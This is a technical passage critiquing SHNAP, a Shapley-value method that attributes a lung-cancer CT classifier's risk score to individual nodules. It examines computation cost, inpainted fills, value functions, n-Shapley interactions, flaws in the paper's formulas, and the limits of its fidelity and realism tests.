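Sobieski and colleagues say the classifier runs take little computation for a realistic number of lung nodules. This is reasonable for LUNA25, where the average scan has one or two. If a run of Sybil took one second, running it on every coalition would take 17 minutes for 10 nodules, nine hours for 15 and 12 days for 20. So an analyst would want to start sampling coalitions between 10 and 15 lesions, or earlier when auditing thousands of scans. For organs with many lesions, the analyst would need to sample from the start, since a brain scan with 30 multiple sclerosis lesions has over a billion coalitions.

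KernelSHAP, a common sampling method, scores a random selection of coalitions and fits the contributions by weighted regression. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* that it concentrates on very small and very large coalitions, where the effect of a single member is easiest to detect. With 20 lesions, the 20 single-lesion coalitions have over five times the total weight of the 184,756 ten-lesion coalitions.

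Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues report that an accurate estimate can take thousands of runs per input, but one of their images can produce over a thousand tokens, far more than the number of lesions in a scan. SHNAP needs more samples than ordinary Shapley values would because it also estimates interactions. For 20 lesions, a regression must estimate 20 separate effects, 190 pairwise interactions and a baseline, so it needs at least 211 coalitions for a unique solution and considerably more for a stable one.

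### Two nodules in one cube

The formula works only if the masks do not overlap. Suppose that in the five-voxel row both masks contained the fourth voxel, whose original value is 0.1, and both patches put −0.6 there. Removing both nodules would then subtract 0.7 twice and give −1.3, much darker than lung. A program that overwrites voxels instead of adding differences would avoid this impossible value, but it could not restore the two nodules separately. Sobieski and colleagues do not say how they handle overlaps. Assigning each shared voxel to the nearer nodule would make the masks disjoint, but the border between them would be somewhat arbitrary.

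Even with disjoint masks, the bridge fills each hole while the other nodules are still in the scan. This is harmless for L, because the bridge's cube is only 6.4 cm wide and a cube around L does not reach the pair in the other lung. But P and Q are so close together that each is in the other's cube.

The five-voxel row can represent this pair, with P at the second voxel and Q at the fourth. The voxel between them is slightly hazy, at −0.4. When the bridge fills P's hole, its input includes this haze and the solid nodule Q beyond it, so the bridge produces −0.5, which is denser than healthy lung. It fills Q's hole with −0.55 for the same reason. Each patch suits a scan in which the other nodule is present. The nodule-free scan contains neither nodule, but both patches still have the extra density. If the bridge had filled both holes together, it might have produced −0.62 and −0.64.

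Filling each nodule separately can distort the attributions in a way that is easy to mistake for a finding about Sybil. Suppose the logit is −0.8 with both nodules, −1.3 with only P, −1.5 with only Q, and −2.0 when a joint fill replaces both. Starting from −2.0, P adds 0.7, Q adds 0.5 and the two together add 1.2, so there is no interaction. Now suppose the extra density in the separately made patches raises the nodule-free logit to −1.7. P then adds 0.4, Q adds 0.2 and the two together add 0.9. The remaining 0.3 looks like an interaction between the nodules but comes entirely from the fills.

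One remedy that adds little computation is to erase both nodules, fill both holes in a single run and cut the two patches from the result. The bridge was trained on masks covering up to 40% of a cube, so it should be able to fill two small holes. This makes the nodule-free scan coherent, but moves the mismatch to the scans that keep one nodule, because the patch replacing the other was generated with both erased. This is probably the smaller problem, since healthy tissue can look much the same whether or not there is a nodule a centimetre away. An analyst could also calculate the interaction both ways and distrust it if the two results differ much.

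### Returning the cubes to the scan

The bridge works with voxels of 1 × 1 × 2 mm. NLST slices have 512 × 512 pixels, so if a slice covers 36 cm, each pixel is 0.7 mm wide. Converting the scan to the bridge's grid therefore loses some detail. Sobieski and colleagues do not say how they return the finished cubes to the original resolution. They may instead give Sybil the converted scan in every version. The loss of detail would then be the same in all of them and largely cancel out, but the version with every nodule present would differ slightly from the original scan.

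They say that their edits preserve most of the image exactly and affect only "select cubic regions". If this means that a program converts each cube back and pastes it in whole, the tissue around the nodule returns slightly blurred, and Sybil's response to the blur counts as part of the nodule's effect. Pasting whole cubes would also spoil the recomposition for P and Q, because the cube with P removed still contains the original Q. Copying only the voxels inside the mask avoids this problem and confines the blur to the mask and its edge. To measure the effect of the remaining blur, an analyst could convert a cube to the bridge's grid and back without removing anything, then check how much Sybil's logit changes.

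### What "absent" means

Sybil needs a complete scan, so removing a nodule means replacing it with something else. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that 26 explanation methods differ only in how they remove a feature, which model output they track and how they summarise the results. A feature is any part of the input that a method treats as a unit, such as the voxels of one nodule. SHNAP tracks the logit of the base risk and summarises the results as Shapley values with interactions. Its way of removing a nodule is harder to classify. The literature has three main options for removal, and each gives a different value function, which is the rule that assigns a number to each coalition.

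| What replaces the removed nodules | Value of a coalition |
|---|---|
| A fixed fill | The logit with one chosen set of voxels in the holes |
| Other patients' data (marginal, or interventional) | The average logit over many scans, each with another patient's voxels in the holes |
| Content that fits the surroundings (conditional) | The average logit over everything that could plausibly be in the holes, given the rest of the scan |

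A fixed fill is simple, but the result depends on which fill the analyst chooses. The marginal average removes that choice, but it pastes in pixels from other patients' scans. On a chest CT, the place where one patient has a nodule may be rib or heart in another, and pasting that in would produce an impossible scan. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) illustrates this with handwritten digits, where splicing pixels from one digit into another yields images that are not digits. Splicing is legitimate only if the parts of an input vary independently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) points out that the marginal and conditional averages agree only in that case.

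Covert and colleagues argue for the conditional average. They prove that, for a model that predicts probabilities, it is the only way of removing features that obeys the laws of probability and matches the real distribution of the data. If the model is as accurate as possible, a coalition's value is the true probability of the outcome given only that coalition's features, so each contribution measures how much information a feature carries. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard.

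Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, think the conditional version is the wrong choice for explaining a model. In their example, two features are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model returns the first feature and ignores the second. When both are 1, the output is 1, which is 0.5 above average. The marginal version attributes all of the 0.5 to the first feature. In the conditional version, if the second feature is known to be 1, the first must be 1 too, so the expected output rises from 0.5 to 1. Averaging over both orders of adding the features gives each one 0.25, although the model never uses the second.

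Covert and colleagues ask what a feature reveals about the outcome, while Janzing and colleagues ask which inputs change the model's output. The second question is the relevant one for an audit of Sybil. If a nodule doesn't affect Sybil's output, its contribution should be zero, even if its presence makes other signs of cancer more likely. *InstaSHAP* (2025) criticises fixed and marginal fills for overemphasising the model's algebraic structure at the expense of the data's statistics, but an auditor wants to know about the model's structure. The more serious objection is that these fills produce unrealistic images, a problem that using generated tissue can largely remove.

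### The value function SHNAP actually computes

In their background section, Sobieski and colleagues give the interventional value function as an average over replacements z drawn from a distribution D, which they do not specify there. If D means other patients' scans, as it usually does, the formula describes splicing in tissue from those scans. Algorithm 1 instead generates one fill for each nodule, based on the surrounding tissue, and scores each recomposed scan once.

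SHNAP computes a fixed-fill Shapley value, because every voxel in a recomposed scan comes from either the original scan or the nodule-free scan. The fixed fill is unusual in being a realistic scan generated for the individual patient. A conditional Shapley value would require filling the holes again for every coalition, because the nodules that remain are part of the surroundings. Its fills would also have to contain nodules as often as they really occur in such places, whereas SHNAP's fills are always meant to be healthy tissue.

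Reusing patches saves time and also ensures that P's contribution is exactly zero if Sybil does not respond to the voxels in P's mask. In that case, restoring P does not change Sybil's output for any coalition. Fresh conditional fills would not guarantee this, because the bridge might redraw a nodule in Q's hole only when P is present, and Q's effect would then be attributed to P.

Covert and colleagues also require that the result of a true removal not depend on the values removed. Blurring doesn't meet this requirement, because a blurred patch is calculated from the values it covers. SHNAP meets it for nodules in separate cubes, provided the masks cover them completely. SHNAP doesn't meet it for P and Q when the bridge fills them separately, because P's patch then depends on Q's voxels. That patch remains in the nodule-free scan, which should contain no trace of Q. Filling both holes in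 one run fixes this too.

The fixed fill also determines what a contribution of zero means. SHNAP compares each nodule with healthy tissue in the same place. If the replacement were an average over nodules from other patients, a harmless-looking nodule could have a negative contribution because it looks less suspicious than most. In a similar example with tabular data from *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), the fixed fill is the average person, so someone of average height and weight gets a contribution of zero for both.

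The interventional formula describes SHNAP if D is the set of nodule-free scans that the bridge could generate for this patient. One run of Algorithm 1 is then an estimate from a single draw. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that an interventional Shapley value is the average of the fixed-fill values over D, so an analyst could repeat the algorithm with new fills and average the contributions. If a contribution varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, averaging 25 runs would reduce the error from random fills to 0.02. The invented patient would then need 75 runs of the bridge and 176 of Sybil, because the original scan needs scoring only once. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the contributions vary between runs.

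Anyone who averages over fills also has to decide whether to average logits or probabilities. If two fills give risks of 10% and 50%, the average probability is 30%, but the average logit is about −1.1, which corresponds to a probability of 25%. The proof by Covert and colleagues concerns averages of probabilities, whereas SHNAP's value function uses logits.

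## From coalition scores to lesion contributions

After the classifier scores every coalition, the analyst must divide the difference between the baseline term and the original scan's logit among the nodules. This requires a rule because one nodule's effect can depend on which others are present.

### Two interchangeable nodules

Suppose a scan has two nodules, and either one alone affects the classifier's output as much as both together. The logit is −3 with neither nodule and −1 with one or both, so the predicted risk rises from 4.7% to 26.9% when at least one is present. Together the nodules add 2 to the logit.

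Removing either nodule alone has an effect of 0, as with occlusion of the small pair in the left lung. Adding either one alone to the nodule-free scan has an effect of 2. These two effects sum to 4, twice the total to be divided between the nodules.

A nodule's Shapley value is its average contribution to the score over both orders of adding the two nodules. The first nodule added raises the score by 2, and the second raises it by 0. Each nodule is first in one order and second in the other, so each gets 1, and the two values sum to the total increase of 2.

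### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953 as a way to divide a payout among players who had earned it together. Here the players are nodules, and the payout is the change in the logit. Three nodules have six possible orders and ten nodules have over three million, but many orders involve the same comparison, so the formula groups them. For N nodules, the Shapley value of nodule i is

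φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! (N − |T| − 1)! / N! ] × [ v(T ∪ i) − v(T) ], summed over every coalition T that does not contain i

Here v(T) is the logit of the scan that keeps the nodules in T, |T| is the number of nodules in T, and T ∪ i is T with nodule i added. The second bracket is the change in the logit when nodule i joins T. The first bracket is the fraction of orderings of the nodules in which exactly the members of T come before nodule i. With three nodules, this weight is 1/3 when T is empty, 1/6 when T contains one of the other two, and 1/3 when T contains both.

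The reason for using this average is that it satisfies four requirements, or axioms. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) note in *KernelSHAP-IQ* that no other way of giving each player a single number satisfies all four. For nodules, the axioms are as follows.

- Efficiency: the contributions sum to the logit of the original scan minus the logit of the nodule-free scan.
- Symmetry: two nodules that change the logit by the same amount in every coalition get the same contribution.
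- Dummy: a nodule that never changes the logit gets zero.
- Linearity: if the analyst adds or averages two sets of coalition logits, the contributions add or average in the same way.

Removing lesions one at a time violates efficiency in the example above, because the contributions add up to 0 instead of 2. Linearity lets an analyst average contributions over repeated fills. None of the axioms concerns medicine. If one of the interchangeable nodules were cancer and the other a harmless scar, each would still get a contribution of 1, because the classifier responds to them identically.

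### What the Shapley value cannot distinguish

The table compares the interchangeable pair with two other pairs that also raise the logit from −3 to −1. For each pair, the logit in the "one nodule" column is the same whichever nodule the scan keeps.

| Pair of nodules | Neither | One nodule | Both | Shapley value of each | Interaction | Main effect of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable | −3 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
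| Independent | −3 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Effective only together | −3 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The Shapley values are the same in every row, but the classifiers behave differently. Removing one nodule would leave the first patient's score unchanged and return the third patient's score to its baseline. An analyst who saw only the Shapley values could not predict either result.

The pairwise interaction separates these cases. For nodules i and j, and a coalition T that contains neither, it is

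Δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T ∪ i ∪ j) − v(T ∪ i) − v(T ∪ j) + v(T)

This is the effect of adding both nodules minus the effects of adding each without the other. For the interchangeable pair it is −1 + 1 + 1 − 3 = −2. A negative interaction means the nodules are partly redundant, and a positive one means they raise the score more together than separately.

If the scan has other nodules, the interaction may depend on which of them are present. The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens proposed in 1999, averages the interaction over all coalitions of those other nodules. Every coalition size gets the same total weight, as in the Shapley value.

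However, listing the interactions next to the Shapley values would count them twice. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) shows that a lesion's Shapley value contains the lesion's own effect, half of each two-lesion interaction that involves the lesion, a third of each three-lesion interaction, and so on. The Shapley values of two nodules therefore already include their whole interaction, half in each.

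Bordt and von Luxburg's n-Shapley values correct for this. The letter n stands for the largest group that gets its own number, so at order 1 they are ordinary Shapley values, and at order 2 they consist of main effects and pairwise interactions. The interactions are those of the Shapley interaction index, written Iᵢⱼ, and the main effect of nodule i is

φᵢ − ½ Σ Iᵢⱼ, summed over every other nodule j

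For each interchangeable nodule, this gives 1 − ½ × (−2) = 2, and the parts sum to 2 + 2 − 2 = 2. The factor of one half is the first in a series of corrections for larger groups. These corrections come from the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in many formulas for sums.

Separating the interactions can change the explanation considerably. Fumagalli and colleagues explained a model that predicted house prices in California. For a house in San Francisco, longitude and latitude both had positive Shapley values. At order 2, the contribution of latitude almost vanished, and most of it moved to the interaction. This makes sense because neither coordinate alone identifies San Francisco. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that a feature can have a Shapley value of zero and still take part in several interactions with different signs. A nodule with a contribution near zero might therefore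 raise the score alongside one neighbour and lower it alongside another.

### A scan with three nodules

Suppose another patient has three nodules, numbered 1 to 3. The table's second column lists the classifier's logits for the eight recomposed scans, and the last two columns show how closely the contributions calculated below reproduce those logits.

| Nodules kept | Logit | Sum using Shapley values | Sum using main effects and interactions |
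|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| 1 | −1.8 | −1.9 | −1.8 |
| 2 | −2.6 | −2.7 | −2.6 |
| 3 | −3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| 1 and 2 | −1.6 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| 1 and 3 | −1.9 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| 2 and 3 | −2.7 | −2.8 | −2.7 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | −1.7 | −1.7 | −1.7 |

Nodule 1 adds 1.2 to the logit of the nodule-free scan, 1.0 when nodule 2 is already present, 1.2 when nodule 3 is, and 1.0 when both are. Weighting these contributions by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3 gives a Shapley value of 0.4 + 0.167 + 0.2 + 0.333 = 1.1. Nodule 2 adds 0.4 when nodule 1 is absent and 0.2 when it is present, so its value is the average, 0.3. Replacing healthy tissue with nodule 3 lowers the logit by 0.1 in every coalition, so its value is −0.1.

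The three values sum to 1.3, which is the difference between −1.7 and −3.0, as efficiency requires.

For nodules 1 and 2, the interaction without nodule 3 is −1.6 + 1.8 + 2.6 − 3.0 = −0.2. With nodule 3 present, it is −1.7 + 1.9 + 2.7 − 3.1, which is also −0.2. The other two pairs have interactions of zero. Subtracting half of −0.2 from the Shapley values of nodules 1 and 2 gives main effects of 1.2 and 0.4, while nodule 3 stays at −0.1. The baseline, main effects and interaction sum to −3.0 + 1.2 + 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.2 = −1.7.

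In this scan, each nodule's main effect equals its effect when it is the only nodule present, because no effect here depends on all three nodules together. The table also illustrates Fumagalli and colleagues' result that adding a pair's interaction and correcting the main effects changes the predicted logit only for coalitions that contain exactly one of the two nodules. The prediction for the full scan was already exact.

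#### Local fidelity

The differences between the second and third columns are what R², or local fidelity, measures. Sobieski and colleagues calculate it over all the coalitions of one scan:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences between the logits and their mean)

An R² of 1 means the contributions reproduce every logit exactly, and 0 means they do no better than predicting the average logit for every coalition. With Shapley values alone, four coalitions have an error of 0.1, so the squared errors sum to 0.04. The mean logit is −2.3, and the squared differences from it sum to 2.64. R² is therefore 1 − 0.04/2.64, or about 0.985. With the interaction included, R² is exactly 1.

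The interaction hardly matters for nodule 1, but it matters for nodule 2, which adds twice as much to the logit when nodule 1 is absent as when it is present. R² is still 0.985 because nodule 1 causes most of the variation between coalitions. When one nodule dominates, R² can be high even if the contributions describe the smaller nodules poorly.

#### Relative nodule contribution

A doctor may first want to know how much of the risk comes from the nodules as a group. The relative nodule contribution, or RNC, is

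RNC = (probability for the original scan − probability for the nodule-free scan) / probability for the original scan

A logit of −1.7 corresponds to a probability of 15.4%, and −3.0 corresponds to 4.7%. The RNC is therefore (15.4 − 4.7)/15.4, or about 69%. The calculation uses only two of the eight scans, so it doesn't depend on Shapley values or how well they fit.

RNC depends on the background as well as on the nodules. If the same nodules added 1.3 to a baseline logit of 0, the probability would rise from 50% to 78.6% and the RNC would be only 36%. Two patients whose nodules raise the logit equally can have very different RNCs, so comparisons between patients should include the baseline term. RNC is negative when the nodules lower the score, and it has no lower limit. If the nodules lower the probability from 10% to 5%, the RNC is −100%.

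### Checking the formulas in the SHNAP paper

Sobieski and colleagues say they use n-Shapley values of order 2, but their formula for the individual terms, Equation 3, is the Shapley interaction index without the correction to the main effects. In the three-nodule scan, the equation gives 1.1, 0.3 and −0.1 for the nodules and −0.2 for an interaction. Adding these to the baseline of −3.0 gives −1.9 instead of −1.7.

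The equation also gives the wrong baseline. It assigns the empty group a weighted average of all eight logits, about −2.3, but the baseline should be the logit of the nodule-free scan, as stated in the text.

This is probably an error in the write-up and not in the results. Sobieski and colleagues calculated the values with an extension of an existing software package for Shapley interactions, and report that adding interactions improved the fit. Without the correction, adding interactions would usually worsen the fit. In the three-nodule scan, R² would fall from 0.985 to 0.955. Anyone who reimplements SHNAP should still take the definition from Bordt and von Luxburg.

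#### Are the contributions unique?

Sobieski and colleagues chose n-Shapley values partly because, they write, efficiency, symmetry and a version of the dummy axiom uniquely determine the decomposition. This claim is too strong when the decomposition includes interactions. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) explain in *Faith-Shap* that even with linearity added, these axioms allow many ways to assign numbers to pairs.

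The size of an interaction depends partly on the choice of index. Suppose a scan has three interchangeable nodules, and the logit is −3 with none of them and −1 with one or more. Order-2 n-Shapley values give each nodule a main effect of 1.67 and each pair an interaction of −1. The Shapley Taylor index, which satisfies the same four axioms, gives main effects of 2 and interactions of −1.33. Both sets sum to 2, the total change in the logit.

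The choice of index matters only when three or more nodules have a joint effect that their pairwise effects don't explain. If no such effect exists, Bordt and von Luxburg prove that the main indices agree and recover the classifier's behaviour exactly. The earlier three-nodule example has no such effect, so it has only one sensible answer.

Tsai and colleagues give an example in which the disagreement is more serious. Eleven people can work on a task that needs at least two. Each person adds 1 to the output, but every pair reduces it by 0.1 through poor cooperation. Two people who start the task have an interaction of 1.9, because neither could do anything alone. If one other person is already there, the interaction is −1.1, and in all larger groups it is −0.1. The Shapley interaction index averages these values over the ten group sizes and gives exactly zero for each pair. Tsai and colleagues'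 own index, Faith-Shap, gives −0.091, close to the −0.1 that applies in nearly every group. A scan will rarely have 11 nodules, but an analyst who sees an interaction near zero should check whether it is small in every coalition or an average of opposite effects.

#### Are they a least-squares fit?

Sobieski and colleagues also call n-Shapley values the unique "least-squares projection" of the coalition logits. A least-squares fit chooses the contributions that minimize the squared errors, but the result depends on how much weight each coalition's error gets, and they call the projection unique without specifying the weights.

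For single-nodule contributions, the claim is true under one particular weighting. The fit must reproduce the nodule-free and original scans exactly, and every other coalition of size s gets a weight proportional to

(N − 1) / [ C(N, s) × s × (N − s) ]

where C(N, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. The solution is the Shapley value. With equal weights for all coalitions, the solution is instead the Banzhaf value, which averages a nodule's effect over coalitions without regard to their size.

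When the fit includes interactions, the same two weightings give the indices that Tsai and colleagues call Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf. The n-Shapley values solve a different problem from Faith-Shap. The two match for up to three nodules and can differ for four or more, though the results will usually be close. With four nodules, a pair's interaction is a weighted average over the four possible coalitions of the other two. The n-Shapley weights are 1/3 when both others are absent, 1/6 for each coalition with one of them, and 1/3 when both are present. The Faith-Shap weights, in the same order, are 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3.

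Fumagalli and colleagues found a two-stage least-squares problem that n-Shapley values of order 2 do solve. The analyst first fits the Shapley values, then fits the interactions to the remaining errors with a different set of weights. Their proof covers four or more features. The SHNAP paper's claim is therefore defensible for this two-stage fit, but wrong for a single fit of all the terms with one weighting.

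The mistake doesn't exaggerate the paper's results. R² gives every coalition equal weight, and n-Shapley values don't maximise it, so another set of main effects and interactions could fit at least as well. For the three interchangeable nodules, R² is 0.81 with n-Shapley values and 0.86 with the best equal-weight fit. But that fit misses every coalition's logit by 0.25, including the original scan's. n-Shapley values match the original scan's logit exactly, which is probably worth the slightly lower R² when explaining one patient's score.

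### Does Sybil treat nodules additively?

Main effects and pairwise interactions fully describe the nodules' effects only if groups of three or more have no further joint effect. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a similar assumption about groups of image regions in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, and use it to decide which combinations to search first. Sobieski and colleagues tested their own hypothesis that Sybil's logit for a given scan is approximately the sum of a baseline, a main effect for each nodule and an interaction for each pair.

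Sobieski and colleagues calculated R² for every scan in the LUNA25 test split and in their own collection of 243 scans. Main effects alone fitted most scans almost perfectly, and the middle half of the R² values was so close to 1 that the box in their plot collapsed to a line. Some scans fitted much less well, but adding interactions removed nearly all of these outliers. The remaining poor fits were mostly scans with unusually large nodules, which are hard for the diffusion bridge to replace. They conclude that the results strongly support their hypothesis.

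Much of this agreement is guaranteed by arithmetic, as the table shows.

| Nodules | Logits to reproduce | Numbers available: baseline and main effects | Numbers available: interactions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 16 | 5 | 11 |
| 5 | 32 | 6 | 16 |

A scan with one nodule has two logits, and the baseline and one main effect always reproduce both. R² would therefore be 1 for any classifier whose score changes, including one that returned random numbers. With two nodules, the baseline and main effects may not reproduce all four logits. For the interchangeable pair, their R² is only 0.33. Adding the interaction gives four numbers to reproduce four logits, so R² is again 1 whatever the classifier does. For outliers with two nodules, their disappearance once the interaction is added is not evidence about Sybil.

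#### How many scans could have failed the test?

Radboud University Medical Center's *The LUNA25 Challenge* (2025) lists 6,163 nodules in 4,069 scans. If every scan has at least one nodule, the remaining 2,094 nodules can be spread over at most 2,094 scans, so at least 1,975 scans (about 49%) have exactly one. The share is higher if some scans have three or more.

Each scan with three or more nodules accounts for at least two of the 2,094 extra nodules, so there can be at most 1,047 such scans. At least 74% of the scans therefore have one or two nodules and must fit perfectly once interactions are included. The box in the plot covers the middle half of the scans, so it collapses at 1 if about three quarters of them fit perfectly. The nodule counts nearly guarantee this regardless of Sybil's scores. These figures are for all of LUNA25, and the test split may differ somewhat.

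The result for main effects alone is better evidence, because only the scans with one nodule fit automatically. If those scans make up 49% of the test split, about half of the others must also fit almost perfectly for the box to collapse, which would be informative about Sybil. If they make up over 75%, the box collapses automatically here too. Sobieski and colleagues plot the number of nodules per scan for both collections but do not report R² by nodule count, so the strength of the evidence remains unclear.

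#### When one nodule dominates

Main effects can also fit well when the classifier isn't additive. This is a concern for Sybil, whose max-pooling branch keeps only the strongest response to each feature. In an extreme case, a classifier's logit would depend only on the most suspicious nodule. If one nodule alone adds 1.2 and another alone adds 0.12, together they add 1.2, so the weaker nodule has no effect when the stronger one is present. Yet Shapley values alone give an R² of 0.994, because the stronger nodule causes nearly all the variation. If the weaker nodule adds 0.4 instead, R² is still 0.93.

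Many patients have one large nodule and a few small ones, so this situation is probably common. Scans with several nodules of similar strength would be a harder test.

#### What scans with three or more nodules would show

With three nodules, seven numbers have to fit eight logits, so a joint effect of all three can now show up as an error. For the three interchangeable nodules, R² is about −0.9 with Shapley values alone, which is worse than using the average logit for every coalition. Adding interactions raises it to 0.81. If scans with three or more similar nodules had R² values of 0.99, that would be good evidence that Sybil does not simply respond to the most suspicious nodule. If their R² values were closer to 0.8, the near-perfect overall result would mostly reflect how few nodules the typical scan has.

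An even stricter test would predict a logit left out of the fit. The main effects and interactions can be calculated from the nodule-free scan and the scans with one or two nodules, then used to predict the logit of the full scan. For the patient with logits between −3.1 and −1.6, the prediction is −1.7, which matches the real logit exactly. For the three interchangeable nodules, each nodule adds 2 alone and each pair has an interaction of −2, so the prediction is −3 + 6 − 6 = −3, but the real logit is −1. The pairwise description therefore predicts that the three nodules together have no effect, even though an R² of 0.81 may look tolerable.

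Both tests need only the logits that SHNAP already calculates. Reporting the size of the errors, in logits, alongside R² would also help. R² measures error relative to the variation between coalitions, so it can be low when the nodules barely affect the score, even if the errors are too small to matter.

#### What additivity would not establish

Sobieski and colleagues also conclude from the fit that Sybil processes nodules as separate units, independently of the background. The test cannot show this independence, even on scans with many nodules, because the background is identical in every coalition of a scan and the analyst calculates contributions separately for each patient. A nodule could add 1.2 to the logit in a healthy lung and 0.3 in a lung damaged by smoking, and R² could still be 1 for both scans. Testing it requires putting the same nodule into different scans, as SNAP does.

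A perfect fit also does not show that the fills are good. If a flaw in a fill changes the logit by the same amount in every image that contains the fill, that error is additive too and does not lower R².

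## Testing whether the edited scans can be trusted

Such a flaw can be too faint to see. Generated tissue may differ consistently from scanned tissue, for example by being slightly less grainy, and Sybil may respond to that difference.

The contribution SHNAP calculates is then the nodule's effect minus the trace's effect. Suppose a patient with an original logit of −1.7 has three nodules, and each adds 0.3 compared with real healthy lung. If the trace in each fill lowers the logit by 0.2, every nodule appears to add 0.5. The nodule-free scan then has a logit of −3.2 instead of −2.6, and the RNC is 75% instead of 55%. If each trace raised the logit by 0.3, the two effects would cancel and all three nodules would seem to have no effect on Sybil's output.

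Sobieski and colleagues name artifacts from the generator as a main limitation of their method. Four of their checks are relevant to this problem: a blinded test with radiologists, repeated runs, a comparison with crude fills, and edits to random parts of the lung.

### Two radiologists and 40 cubes

Two board-certified radiologists looked at 40 cubes cut from NLST scans. Half showed real healthy tissue, and half showed places where the bridge had removed a nodule. The region to judge was always at the centre, so the radiologists did not have to search for an edit, and each cube included enough untouched tissue around it for comparison. They classified each cube as real or synthetic and were right 57% of the time, which was not significantly different from guessing (exact binomial test).

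The study is too small to show that the radiologists were guessing. If both radiologists judged every cube, there were 80 answers. The standard error is √(0.57 × 0.43 / 80), or about 0.055, which gives a 95% interval for their accuracy from 0.46 to 0.68. The uncertainty is probably a little greater, because two people looking at the same cubes tend to make the same mistakes. If the radiologists could identify 60% of cubes correctly, a study of this size would fail to detect that ability nearly two times in three.

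The radiologists also had a significant tendency to answer "real", which Sobieski and colleagues take as further evidence of high fidelity. This suggests that the fills had no glaring flaws, but a habit of answering "real" also pulls accuracy towards 50%, however well readers can tell the cubes apart. If the readers recognised 34 of 40 real cubes and 12 of 40 synthetic ones, they would be right in 46 of 80 cases, or 57.5%, yet they would have answered "synthetic" twice as often for synthetic cubes as for real ones. Correcting for the bias with signal detection theory, which separates a reader's ability from such habits, would give an accuracy of about 60%.

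Passing a test like this is still informative, because generated images can fail it. In *Eyes Tell the Truth* (2025), radiologists correctly identified 86% of real chest X-rays and 74% of synthetic ones, and their accuracy rose to 96.7% when they voted as a group. Those images were entirely synthetic, though, so they gave radiologists much more to find fault with than a small inpainted region surrounded by real lung would.

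Given the reading study, obvious flaws are unlikely, at least for typical nodules in scans like those the bridge was trained on. We can't learn much from the study's 20 synthetic cubes about the unusually large nodules that the bridge handles badly.

### Why a network may notice what a radiologist misses

A classifier receives voxel values as numbers, so it can add up differences across hundreds of voxels even when each difference is too faint for a radiologist to see on a screen. In *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (Li, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a radiologist correctly classified 72.3% of a mixture of real and generated ultrasound, MRI, CT and X-ray images, while a network trained for the task classified 89.8% correctly.

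Different generators can also leave similar traces. In *CTForensics* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a detector trained on real CT slices and the output of a single generator averaged 96% accuracy when tested on ten generators. Two of the ten edited tumours in real scans rather than generating whole images.

The closest case to SHNAP is *M3Dsynth* (Zingarini, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2023), an older dataset of lung CT scans in which three generators were used to insert, enlarge, shrink or remove nodules. A detector trained on ordinary generated images was only 45% to 52% accurate on these edits, no better than guessing. After training on edited CT scans, it was at least 91% accurate, even when the test edits came from a different generator than the training edits.

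These results show that the fills contain detectable traces. This is less worrying for attribution, because Sybil wasn't trained to detect them, and the detector without CT training did poorly at finding them. However, a fill could still shift Sybil's score without Sybil detecting that it is fake. For example, a smoother patch might resemble a kind of tissue to which Sybil gives lower risk scores.

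Zingarini and colleagues also ran a nodule classifier on their edited scans. Before editing, it mostly gave malignant nodules higher scores than benign ones. After editing, the shrunken or removed nodules scored like the original benign ones, and the inserted or enlarged nodules like the original malignant ones. This suggests the classifier responded mainly to the anatomy in the generated tissue, although a modest shift caused by traces of the editing would not be visible in overlapping histograms.

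### Repeated runs

Sobieski and colleagues ran SHNAP five times on their collection of 243 scans, with new random noise in the bridge each time, and calculated the standard deviation of every contribution. The standard deviations cluster near zero, both in logits and in probabilities. The logit result is the more demanding test, since contributions measured in probability can look stable just because the patient's risk is low. At a risk of 2%, for example, a change of 0.2 in the logit moves the probability by only about 0.4 percentage points.

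The stability across runs rules out artifacts that the bridge produces only occasionally and that happen to change Sybil's output, because they would make some runs differ sharply from the others. According to Sobieski and colleagues, the stability also reduces the risk of "adversarial artifacts" more generally, but this doesn't follow for a trace that every fill contains. Suppose five runs give a nodule contributions of 0.52, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.48, with a standard deviation of only 0.016. If the nodule's real effect is 0.3 and the same trace adds 0.2 in every run, all five results are too high by about 0.2, and averaging more runs would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

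The stability would be easier to interpret if the paper reported how much the five fills differ from each other, since nearly identical fills would give nearly identical contributions however sensitive Sybil was to the choice of tissue. It would also help to report the standard deviation relative to the size of the contribution. Many nodules barely affect Sybil's score, and their contributions may be close to zero in every run, which adds to the cluster but is little evidence of stability for the nodules that do affect the score.

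### The comparison with crude fills

The contributions varied far more between the four constant fills than between runs of the bridge, so Sobieski and colleagues conclude that crude fills are inconsistent and their method is stable.

The comparison is unfair because repeated runs measure only the noise within one kind of fill. Filling a nodule with the average density five times would give exactly the same contribution each time, so a constant fill would score better than the bridge on this test.

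The constant fills disagree with each other, which is still a good argument against using them. To show that the bridge's results depend less on the choice of fill, one would have to compare them with results from other realistic fills and find that they roughly agree.

### Editing lung that has no nodule

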